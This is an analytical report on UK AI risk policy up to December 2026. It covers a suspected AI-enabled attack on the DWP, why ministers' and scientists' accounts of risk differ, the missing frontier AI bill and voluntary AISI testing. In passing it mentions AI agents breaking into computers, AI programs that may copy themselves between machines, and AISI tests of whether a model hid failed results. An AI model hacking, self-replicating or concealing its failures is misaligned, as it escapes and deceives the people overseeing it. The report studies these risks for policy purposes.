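In the last week of November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to take services offline. TRT Haber reported that on the fifth day millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of the DWP's online systems. By 1 December the government had not said who was responsible, but Burnham had ordered an urgent investigation into the cause and a quick review of every department's cyber defences.

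The government suspected that the attackers had used AI but had not confirmed it. Downing Street said that, while investigations continued, the speed and nature of the attack "suggested it was enabled by AI tools". IBTimes UK reported that the government was treating the attack as AI-enabled. Speed is only indirect evidence, because hackers have used fast automated tools for decades. Investigators may have had better evidence that they could not publish.

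Other accounts were more definite. The Associated Press said Burnham had disclosed that the attack was "enabled using AI tools". ITPro called the attack "AI-fuelled" and Engadget called it an "AI-powered hack", both stating this as fact. Someone who read only these reports would have thought investigators had reached a conclusion.

Even a confirmed finding would need more detail, because "AI-enabled" covers very different events. A criminal might ask a chatbot to write an email that tricks an official into giving away a password, or might send an AI agent to find its own way into the network. Both would be misuse, a danger that ministers had described since 2023, and neither would require AI that can improve itself. An agent that attacked without instructions would be a loss of control. Engadget mentioned that people were wondering about "rogue AI" after a series of hacks, but gave no evidence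 of it in this case.

The attack is therefore weak evidence for the letter's central claim, whatever investigators find, but it probably mattered more politically. Burnham could tell MPs about a danger that had already affected people waiting for their benefits, and the release cited the attack to show why cyber defences mattered. Listeners could easily have taken the attack as an early sign of the tipping point he described at the same hearing.

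Burnham also told the committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals or breakdown, so this could mean seven reports after six or 700 after 600. Reports may also have increased because organisations became more likely to suspect AI, and to report it, after months of news about AI agents breaking into computer systems, although The Straits Times described the increase as a rise in attacks.

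### Reactions up to early December

British commentators mostly accepted the warning and discussed Burnham's motives and timing. Tom Ough wrote in UnHerd that it had taken the DWP attack and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI, and that the delay reflected badly on him. Andrew McDonald of Politico thought Downing Street felt it had to show it had a grip on the issue. He also welcomed the decision to tell the public more as the risks began to have real effects. Robert Booth wrote in The Guardian that Burnham could soon influence how other countries respond. The Week collected these views and warned that the prime minister's timetable might change again, as his priorities had in his first four months.

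Some people wanted him to go further. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that the government should consider making transparency a condition of operating in Britain, because AI companies were unlikely to be transparent voluntarily. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the BBC that he expected very many hacking incidents in 2027, and that some could involve AI programs that copy themselves between computers.

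The sharpest scepticism was about the AI companies. Pankit Desai, head of the cybersecurity firm Sequretek, told Business Standard in *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that they were responsible for much of the "fear mongering" about AI. He argued that American developers were losing ground to cheaper Chinese models and wanted rules they could write themselves. Desai was responding to Amodei's November essay, not to AISI, and he too sells a product in this market. His criticism is still relevant to Burnham's warning, because the prime minister had consulted Amodei and Hassabis two days before the hearing, and AISI's figures on AI research came from Anthropic and OpenAI. It is much less relevant to AISI's own tests, which caused OpenAI some embarrassment.

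Desai's practical objection was that nobody can block models above a certain capability level until someone works out how to measure capability, and he noted that Amodei had admitted the measures were still in development. This is a difficulty for any plan based on a tipping point, because a government that wants to act before AI can improve itself needs to agree in advance which test result would show that the moment is near.

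Official advice to the public was more modest than the prime minister's language. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to disconnect systems that did not need the internet, take old systems offline and treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said that only the urgency was new. Within days of the hearing, Narayan suggested that people open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience".

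## Why do political and technical accounts of the same risk diverge?

When Downing Street left the words "highly uncertain" out of its November 2026 press release, officials may have been shortening a complicated message, trying to justify the prime minister's plans, or relying too heavily on what AI companies told them. Researchers who study science and government had proposed explanations for differences between political and technical accounts long before ministers discussed AI. These explanations imply different predictions about what politicians will do with a technical claim, so the British record provides a rough test of them.

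### How qualifications get lost

Doubts can fall away as a claim passes from researchers to the public. In *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie (1990) found a more specific pattern in how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The engineers who built and tested the guidance systems knew their weaknesses and had doubts about them. People who opposed the missiles or preferred bombers also had doubts. The most certain people were committed to the missile programme and used the engineers' figures but had not produced them. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research, this group sits in a dip in the middle, called the "certainty trough". In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) used the pattern to correct the common assumption that people trust a technology more the better they know it.

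If the certainty trough exists in British AI policy, AISI's testers would hedge the most, while ministers, their advisers and press officers would sound surer, though not necessarily more alarmed. A minister committed to growth would sound too sure that AI is safe, and one who wants an international agreement would sound too sure that it is dangerous.

Matt Clifford's TalkTV interview in June 2023 is a well-known example of lost qualifications. Clifford, who was advising Rishi Sunak on the new AI taskforce, spoke less than a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. According to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), he said that people could already use AI to devise biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, and that the models he expected in two years could make such threats dangerous enough to "kill many humans – not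 all humans". He called two years the "bullish end of the spectrum" for machines overtaking human intelligence. Asked for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not zero".

The headlines kept Clifford's mention of deaths and his two-year timeframe. McShane's (2023) LBC story, *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and ‘kill many humans’*, stayed fairly close to his words. Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years warns Sunak adviser* applied the timeframe to the deaths rather than to the models, and added that society might have just two years to "save the world". It also reported his answer on the chance of extinction as "zero" percent. The Verdict article therefore made Clifford sound more alarmed about the next two years, and less worried about extinction, than he was.

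Clifford later said that headlines about AI killing many people within two years did not reflect his views, according to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns*. His complaint is fair about Verdict's version but weaker about LBC's, because the most alarming words LBC used were his own.

The difference between the two versions mattered once the two years had passed. In December 2025 AISI reported that AI help made non-experts much more likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus, which partly supports a forecast about what models could do. Verdict's headline, read as a forecast of deaths, was wrong.

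The interview is good evidence that qualifications get lost, but it doesn't fit MacKenzie's trough well, because journalists are not committed to AI as missile officers were to missiles. Clifford himself belongs in the middle group, since he advised on policy and did not test models, yet he hedged his answers on extinction and superintelligence. His remark about current AI fits the theory better, because he stated as fact that "You can use AI today to create new recipes for bio weapons". Eight months later, a Lords committee still described AI help with such weapons as a possibility.

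### Advisers who do not recommend policy

Other differences may come from the job that advisers have agreed to do. Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, described four possible roles in *The Honest Broker* (2007). Suppose that a town is worried about flooding and consults an expert on rivers:

- A *pure scientist* publishes research on rainfall and takes no interest in what the town does.
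- A *science arbiter* answers the council's factual questions, such as how high the river could rise.
- An *issue advocate* campaigns for a flood wall.
- An *honest broker* sets out the choices, including a wall, moving some houses or doing nothing, with the likely results of each.

Pielke used "honest broker" to mean an adviser who offers a range of policies, though people often apply the term to any neutral adviser. When DSIT announced AISI's Trends Report in December 2025, it said the report made no policy recommendations but gave decision-makers clear data on what AI systems could do, which is closer to the role Pielke called a science arbiter. GO-Science was nearer to an honest broker in October 2023, when it listed options such as compulsory reporting and recommended none of them.

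On Pielke's account of advisers' roles, political and technical texts should differ most over remedies, because advisers leave those to ministers. Pielke thought advisers who act as arbiters in this way were most useful when people shared a goal and the facts were fairly certain, as when a tornado is coming and everyone wants to reach shelter. AISI's tests for help with biological weapons come close to meeting these conditions, since almost everyone wants to prevent such attacks. Recursive self-improvement suits the arrangement less well, because AISI's directors were highly uncertain about it and people disagree about how much growth to give up for the sake of caution. For such cases, Pielke advised experts to argue openly for a policy or to set out several.

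In a 1983 paper, the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn gave a less flattering account of scientists' neutrality. He used the term "boundary-work" for their efforts to separate science from other activities in ways that win them authority or protect their independence. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who wanted more public support for science. Tyndall stressed the practical uses of science when he compared it with religion, but stressed that scientists sought knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering.

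Officials described a similarly limited role for AISI. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, said in DSIT's announcement that the institute's job was to "cut through speculation with rigorous science". The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* said the report would be "used to inform policy decisions", which is compatible with that job because scientists can inform a decision without recommending one. The arrangement also suits both sides, because AISI avoids arguments that might lose it the companies' cooperation, and ministers can cite its findings without having to explain why they rejected its advice.

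Gieryn's theory predicts that the boundary will move when circumstances change, and it has. In April 2026 AISI recommended security updates and access controls, which few people would oppose, but did not call for a law. In May it published expert judgements about the future of human oversight, and in November its directors wrote to the prime minister about what they believed could happen. AISI may have chosen safe recommendations to protect its reputation, or its staff may have gone beyond test scores because the risks had changed. Pielke and Gieryn would both expect a report without policy recommendations, so the disclaimer is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

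### Jobs at AI companies

Critics of the government's AI policy often explain it by the influence of AI companies. This explanation is easy to apply too broadly. In 2023 some critics said companies used talk of extinction to avoid regulation, while others said companies used it to get rules that would hurt their rivals. If both alarm and reassurance count as evidence of company influence, no government statement could be evidence against it.

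Clifford's later career brought the question to Parliament. He had helped set up the taskforce and the Bletchley summit, written the government's plan for AI and growth, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science. The Stack's *UK’s ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that Anthropic announced on 2 September 2026 that he would lead its work with governments outside North America. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, which was a customer of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

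Two days later, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked the government how it had assessed the conflict and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal (staying out of the decisions concerned).

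Clifford decided on 6 September to step down from ARIA, saying he did not want his new job to distract from its work. The next day, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked the business secretary in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) whether the department had considered how the arrangement would look to the public. He also asked the government to publish its assessment.

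The science minister, McDonald (2026), answered Onwurah on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, including recusal from decisions that might benefit Anthropic. Clifford would stay at ARIA until 6 November under tighter conditions. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald was confident in these measures but had asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the process. He did not say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal, which was probably Onwurah's most important question.

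Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper, and his job at Anthropic does little to explain his television warning. He gave the warning more than three years before he joined the company, and at the time he called for global regulation of AI companies. There is no evidence that he already hoped for such a job.

Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position if it later wants to argue for caution. Sunak has since taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft. Brake's argument is about the government's bargaining power, and it could be right even if every official had described the risks accurately.

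### Evidence that only the companies hold

The companies' control of information is a better-supported explanation than the jobs they offer. Anthropic gave the non-profit METR access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that the company's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

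Byrne asked why Anthropic had removed confidential passages from METR's report. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company that the details could help other AI developers. Anthropic would not give the details to the committee, and White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are loose. In March 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether ministers had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with the companies. Narayan replied that the agreements were meant "to support industry cooperation" and referred the questioner to the published texts.

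If access matters, official claims should have the most support where government scientists can run their own tests and the least where companies hold the data. The evidence behind AISI's November 2026 letter fits this pattern. AISI could test for itself whether a model hid failed results, but it relied on figures from OpenAI and Anthropic to show how much AI research AI systems were doing. Those figures may be accurate, and AISI might have reached the same conclusion with full access. But ministers had less independent evidence on self-improvement, the subject of the prime minister's strongest warning, than on hacking.

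### Do the experts share one source?

Advisers can also influence one another when no money is involved. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe people concerned about the most serious AI risks as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

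These activities reinforce one another. The study opens with an imaginary American student who joins a reading group, follows online debates about AI and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the same forums. Wealthy donors helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many projects through the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed when his company went bankrupt, but the community continued.

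The study suggests a reason for ministers to be careful about expert agreement. If five advisers at a company, a university and a government institute all took an estimate from the same forum, a minister who consulted them would hear the same estimate five times. This could make a disputed idea look better established than it is.

Ahmed and colleagues did not examine other communities in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety is unusual. AI ethics researchers also have their own networks, and researchers in both fields mostly collaborate within their own. How people came to hold a belief is also weak evidence of whether it is true. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers who worked outside academia avoided its drawbacks but may have lost some of its strengths.

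The community is also only part of the research field. In the papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed, the most common subject was how systems handle noisy or unusual data, which has little to do with extinction. This finding is consistent with the other study, because that study covers online forums that the review left out.

AISI's staff come from varied backgrounds, which should make a single outlook less likely. AISI also underestimated AI in its forecast about its hardest cyber test. This is slight evidence against the idea that shared beliefs lead its staff to exaggerate, though it was only one forecast.

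### When ministers have good reason to differ

A technical assessment leaves out most of what a minister has to consider, such as what a policy would cost, who would pay and what else the money could fund. After the Bletchley summit, Clifford told MPs that AI raised "political, economic and societal questions" as well as technological ones, according to a House of Commons transcript.

People who agree about a danger can therefore want different policies. In June 2023 Clifford called for global regulation. The same week Lucy Powell, Labour's digital spokesperson, said developers should need a licence to build advanced models, as companies do for medicines and nuclear power. Ministers initially planned no new law. All three positions are compatible with the same view of what AI could do.

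If this explains the gap, politicians should repeat the scientists' estimate accurately and differ only over the remedy, preferably with reasons. The most damaging British example of confusing the estimate with the remedy was the handling of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. For years ministers told the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 they announced that the disease had probably passed to people, in whom it causes a fatal brain illness.

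A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips concluded that ministers and officials had sincerely believed the risk to people was remote, and that the government had not lied. They were so anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction that they kept reassuring the public. When the truth came out, people felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government told them about risk. In a Commons debate in February 2001, a speaker said that ministers had known since February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about human health, but had not told the public (Hansard, 2001).

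Scientists contributed to this too. Early projections assumed that BSE would behave like a similar disease in sheep. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* noted that Phillips criticised civil servants much more than scientists. It also reported his findings that the government had given its scientific advisers a policy role they had not sought and that officials had misread their advice.

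Phillips wrote that an advisory committee should not "water down" its assessment of a risk for fear of alarming the public, and that "Uncertainty can justify action", as The Independent reported. Both lessons apply directly to AI. Ministers could legitimately have decided that a precaution was too expensive for farmers, but they were wrong to let their wish for calm affect how they described the danger.

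Sunak did fairly well by this standard in October 2023, when he told people not to lose sleep over AI but also told them that experts disagreed. DSIT's December 2025 press release was closer to the BSE pattern, because it began with improvements in safeguards and left out AISI's warning about an irreversible loss of control. Burnham could cite Phillips in support of acting on an uncertain warning, but Downing Street fell short of this standard of openness when it published the warning without mentioning the uncertainty.

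BSE is a slightly unfair precedent for judging reassurance in general. The BSE inquiry took 30 months and filled 16 volumes because the reassurance had turned out to be wrong. Governments rarely investigate reassurances that turned out to be right, so the best-documented cases make reassurance look less justified than it usually is.

### Which explanations fit the British record?

The table compares four government statements with their technical sources.

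| Statement | Main change from the technical source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak's speech, October 2023 | Left out what would have to happen before AI could threaten humanity's existence | Somewhat more alarming |
| DSIT's press release, December 2025 | Put safeguards first and left out the worst case | More reassuring |
| Ministers' letter to businesses, April 2026 | Very little | None |
| Downing Street's press release, November 2026 | Left out "highly uncertain" | More alarming |

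The explanation that qualifications get lost has the best support. Three of the four statements left out something that would have made readers less sure, and the last two omissions in the table suited the government's aims at the time, which were promoting growth in 2025 and seeking international rules in late 2026. This fits MacKenzie's idea that the most certain people are those who are committed to a programme but did not produce the evidence for it. However, four cases are not many, and the April letter is an exception. Ministers wrote it two days after AISI published a single clear result, so there was less time and less material to distort.

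The published texts do not show whether the officials felt certain. A press officer could delete words expressing uncertainty because they believe the danger is beyond doubt, or only because they want a shorter sentence.

Much of the disagreement over remedies arises because ministers have wider duties than their advisers. AISI measured what models could do, and ministers decided whether to legislate. This difference does not explain why politicians omitted caveats, because they can weigh costs and values without overstating the certainty of the evidence.

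Company influence is the hardest explanation to judge, because a minister persuaded by lobbyists to keep testing voluntary could give the same speech as one who honestly feared that a law would harm growth. Records of meetings and early drafts of policy papers would help to distinguish the two. Drafts of the November press release should show who removed "highly uncertain", and perhaps why.

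## How has the gap shaped UK law, institutions and spending?

British ministers have accepted since February 2024 that the law will eventually need to impose duties on the companies building the most powerful AI models, but by the start of December 2026 they had not introduced a bill to do so. In that time they expanded a testing institute, funded AI for growth and defence, and began to tighten cyber security law, but almost none of this requires AI developers to do anything.

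### The history of the AI bill

In its February 2024 response to the consultation on its March 2023 AI white paper, the UK government still wanted to regulate most AI according to how people use it. But it admitted that this approach might miss serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models, because one flaw could cause harm in many industries at once and no single regulator would be responsible for it. The government expected all countries, "in time", to want binding rules on how developers design and release these models.

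By then ministers and their critics largely agreed about the problem but disagreed about timing. The government would introduce binding rules only once it decided that existing measures were no longer adequate, according to Mondaq's *UK government response to AI regulation consultation*. This left ministers to judge when that point had come. The government feared that early rules would fail, become outdated quickly or hold back innovation. On the day of the response, Michelle Donelan told a Lords committee that "lurching towards legislation" could "bind our hands", Computer Weekly reported. The law firm DAC Beachcroft expected a government update on the subject by the end of 2024, but Sunak lost office in July.

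Labour had sounded more decided in opposition. In February 2024 Peter Kyle promised a statutory code that would force AI companies to share their test results, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The party's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Computer Weekly.

The promise weakened within two weeks of the election. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Most of the other commitments in the speech had the names of bills in brackets beside them, but this one did not. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, pointed out that the science department had already been working on draft AI legislation, and suggested that the draft was not ready or that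 ministers wanted to consult again.

The next King's Speech came on 13 May 2026, a month after AISI published its alarming results for Mythos Preview. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the absence of an AI bill conspicuous. AI did appear in plans for a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses try out new products in real settings under controlled conditions (Lewis Silkin, *King's Speech 2026*, 2026). Companies could test AI tools in these settings with fewer safeguards than usual (Figueiredo, *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*, 2026). In under two years, the main AI proposal in the government's programme had changed from placing new requirements on developers to relaxing existing ones.

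Ministers did not formally withdraw the manifesto promise. In February 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, which leaves room for exceptions for a few models. In July, in a Lords exchange recorded as *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation*, a minister said the government would legislate "where we need to". Narayan's written statement of 7 September addressed the recent incidents involving AI agents but listed no frontier AI bill. In October he said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro. The measures Burnham announced on 30 November did not include a frontier AI bill either.

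The technical evidence grew stronger throughout this period, but the legal commitment became vaguer and then dropped out of the programme. If ministers had been waiting for better evidence, the commitment should have become firmer.

### What voluntary testing depends on

Britain has relied on the companies' cooperation instead of a law. At Bletchley, leading developers pledged to give the new institute priority access to their systems. Seven companies had already published their safety policies at Donelan's request. In February 2024, the government acknowledged the weakness of this approach, writing that companies were competing intensely to release better models and that their commercial incentives might not always match the public good.

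The arrangement mostly worked for more than two years. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, according to Anthropic's Jack Clark in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). AISI also got access to Mythos Preview in 2026.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. It had never before left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The case soon became international news, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) treated it as part of a wider problem of openness. Anthropic gave no public reason. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for the decision, but nobody had confirmed this, according to *Anthropic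 отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of a Financial Times report by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika.

In June the American government temporarily barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after it learned of a way around their safeguards. In August, before Mythos 5.1 came out, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean for Britain.

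The Cabinet Office was calmer in public. A spokesperson replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. That was true, but a test of one company's model provides very little evidence about the safeguards on another's.

Later in September the Trump administration did intervene, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The news broke the same week Burnham was at the United Nations, asking other countries to give AISI a leading role in AI safety.

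The US reversed course within about three weeks. Reuters relayed The Telegraph's account of the reversal in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI would again test the models before release, and credited conversations at a recent summit with King Charles. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that, when asked how long the agreement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

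The two episodes exposed different weaknesses. In early September, a company could leave AISI out without having to explain why. In late September, a foreign government could ask companies to stop cooperating, and Britain could respond only through diplomacy. A law could fix the first problem for models on sale in Britain, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1 at launch if, as the Financial Times reported, Anthropic offered it only to vetted American organisations. A law would do less about the second problem, because a company given opposite instructions by London and Washington would be under great pressure to obey the government of the country where it is based.

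### From a description of the risk to a remedy

Since 2023, ministers have described AI in terms of extinction, growth and security, and each description made some remedies seem more natural than others. A possible global danger with very uncertain evidence seems to call for talks between governments and more research, so Sunak held a summit and founded AISI.

Labour's first large AI policy was about growth. Kyle told MPs in January 2025 that the government's aim of growing the economy and rebuilding public services shaped its approach to AI (*Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*). The plan contained 50 actions, and a year later the government said it had met its commitments on 38 of them (DSIT, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2026). That is a much better record than on the manifesto promise, but the plan was easier to carry out because ministers can fund a data centre without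 passing an act of Parliament.

Ministers followed the plan with funding in November 2025. They announced almost £500 million for a unit to invest in British AI companies, up to £250 million of free computing power for researchers and start-ups, and up to £100 million to buy British AI hardware, according to DSIT's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*.

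The third description, security, is usually linked to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Fear of AI did not produce the bill. According to Pinsent Masons, ministers announced legislation on the cyber security of critical infrastructure in July 2024, which was well before AISI published its first Trends Report and seven months before Kyle put "security" in the institute's name. The bill was already before Parliament when AI agents started breaking into computer systems, which made it the most readily available way to introduce new protections.

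The link between how ministers describe AI risk and what they do about it is also looser for AISI. Sunak founded it amid talk of extinction, and it has kept expanding under ministers who preferred to talk about economic growth and then about security. Its methods suited all of them, because testing a model for hacking skills is useful whichever risk a minister fears most. The summits rely on talks between governments and voluntary action by companies, the Action Plan directs public money and regulators, and the cyber bill places duties on organisations that attackers might target.

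### The National Risk Register

In the 2023 National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies, officials classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy or national security. They gave cyberattacks on infrastructure separate entries, each with a worst-case scenario and scores for likelihood and impact.

Planners can rehearse a specific scenario, but a warning that AI is a long-term challenge gives them nothing specific to practise. For example, a hospital told to expect four days without its computers could print patient lists, train staff to work on paper and discover in a drill that its paper forms are out of date. The lack of an AI-specific scenario matters little for AI-enabled cyberattacks, because the hospital needs the same paper forms whether or not the attackers used AI. It matters more for an incident with no conventional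 equivalent, such as an AI agent that copies itself from one company's servers to another's.

The government planned a separate AI risk register in 2024, but it seems to have started preparing for AI incidents late. Narayan included preparation for "serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems" among the new measures announced in October 2026 (WAM, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

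It is hard to show that the classification caused the delay. Giving cyberattacks separate entries did not ensure good preparation. According to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*, a flaw in PHP, a common programming language, took 32 government services temporarily offline in October 2026. The attack on the benefits system followed a month later.

### One risk from forecast to law

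AI-enabled cyberattack is the risk on which ministers and scientists have agreed most closely, so disagreement about the danger should have caused little delay.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The government's intelligence-based paper forecasts that AI will make attacks faster, larger and more effective | – |
| July 2024 | Ministers announce cyber security legislation | 9 months |
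| 18 December 2025 | AISI reports that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks has risen from under 9% to 50% in two years | 17 months |
| 13 April 2026 | AISI publishes its results for Mythos Preview | 4 months |
| 15 April 2026 | Ministers warn company leaders in an open letter | 2 days |
| 13 May 2026 | Ministers include the cyber bill in the new session's programme | 4 weeks |
| 12 October 2026 | Narayan says ministers will look at strengthening the bill against AI threats | 5 months |
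| 24 October 2026 | The Treasury announces new money for AI security | 12 days |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham promises an amendment to the bill | 5 weeks |

Ministers made a statement two days after the Mythos results and announced funding about six months after them. The length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete more than doubles in six months, according to the trend Narayan reported in September. The bill was still not law 28 months after ministers first announced it.

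Some of this delay is reasonable, because Parliament should take longer to consider new fines for hospitals and water companies than two ministers take to sign a letter. The parliamentary session also ended before the bill had passed, and DLA Piper (2026) listed it among those the government would reintroduce in the next session.

The bill's scope is a bigger problem than its speed. When attackers disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions in November, the bill did not cover government services, so the department would have had no new duties even if the bill had been in force. Burnham's amendment would only commit ministers to review whether the bill should cover those services.

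The bill also does little about the companies whose models attackers might use. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute noted in October that ministers were still only considering incident reporting, and that it might apply only to the "victims", the operators of essential services. Narayan did tell developers in his speech that day not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no legal power to stop them.

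### What ministers decided in November 2026

When Burnham warned MPs on 30 November, 10 Downing Street listed measures at very different stages.

| Measure | Status on 30 November | Who else has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cabinet committee, chaired by the prime minister | Decided | Nobody |
| £500 million for AI security | Already in the Budget | Nobody outside Britain |
| Review of every department's cyber defences | Ordered | Nobody |
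| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December | Nobody |
| Amendment on government services | Promised | Parliament |
| AISI's draft of international standards | Promised | The G20, before countries adopt them |
| "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails | Proposed | The G20 countries |

The Cabinet committee is the main change to how the government works. Responsibility for AI has been divided since Burnham broke up DSIT in July, and a committee chaired by the prime minister can settle disputes between departments quickly. Its job is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", so the same ministers will weigh growth against caution. The committee cannot compel companies to do anything without a law.

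AISI's letter cannot have caused the £500 million, since the directors dated it 29 November and the Treasury had set out most of the spending on 24 October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four security items:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £120 million for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
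- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" of AI-based defences

The items on the Treasury's list add up to £415 million. Downing Street said the £500 million would also protect schools, hospitals and councils, which may account for the rest. However, its description of the money does not mention biosecurity, and without that item the Treasury's list covers only £250 million, half of the total.

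Even so, the balance of spending had changed. Security accounts for roughly two-thirds of the itemised money in the Treasury's October list, with about £206 million for other purposes such as British AI companies, chip design and local projects, whereas the November 2025 package was almost entirely about growth. AISI's extra money equals a third of the £360 million in funding it had reported by May.

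The government still depends closely on the companies it might regulate, as the biosecurity plan shows. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government is paying £100 million for it.

The Manchester Compact is the most ambitious proposal and the least certain. According to IBTimes UK, Burnham hopes to reach agreement on it at the G20 summit on 27–28 November 2027. That is almost a year after he said the world was "at the tipping point". President Trump had called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme" in September. Without the United States, a compact would have little control over most of the companies that build the leading models.

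Britain could impose two of Burnham's four guardrails by itself, by requiring developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risks. Committees of MPs have asked for laws to do the same. Britain will be asking the other G20 members to accept these duties before it has placed them on any developer at home, though a government can reasonably prefer an international rule to a national one that companies may avoid.

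### Why has there been no law?

The gap between ministers and scientists explains less of UK AI policy than it might seem to, because the two groups held similar views on the likelihood of harm. In its February 2024 response, the government already accepted that voluntary measures might be too weak for the risk, and no official assessment since then has made the risk look smaller.

Lack of parliamentary time is the least convincing of the other explanations. The session that began in July 2024 lasted almost two years, and ministers then planned 37 bills for the next one, which was expected to last until summer 2027, according to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026). Politics may explain shorter delays, since Sunak called an early election in 2024 and Starmer was in serious trouble by May 2026. But the lack of a bill over two and a half years looks more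 like a choice about priorities.

The government's growth policy is a better explanation, partly because ministers say so. In July 2026 a minister opened her reply to peers' questions about AI legislation by describing the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would also strengthen regulators' duty to promote growth. The preference for practical guidance over rules has continued under Burnham. The law firm TLT (2026) saw it in a toolkit published in September to help public bodies manage the risks of AI. But the government also tightened cyber security rules for thousands of businesses, which it would not have done if it cared only about growth, so the growth policy explains a reluctance to regulate AI developers in particular.

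The influence of relations with Washington is harder to assess. In September 2025 the two governments signed a technology agreement in which they praised each other's "pro-innovation legal and regulatory regimes" (UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding*). A new law on American companies would have been hard to reconcile with that agreement, and the events of September 2026 showed how much Britain could lose. However, Labour had already softened its promise in July 2024, six months before Trump returned to office, so pressure from his administration can't explain the original change, though it may help explain why the promise stayed soft.

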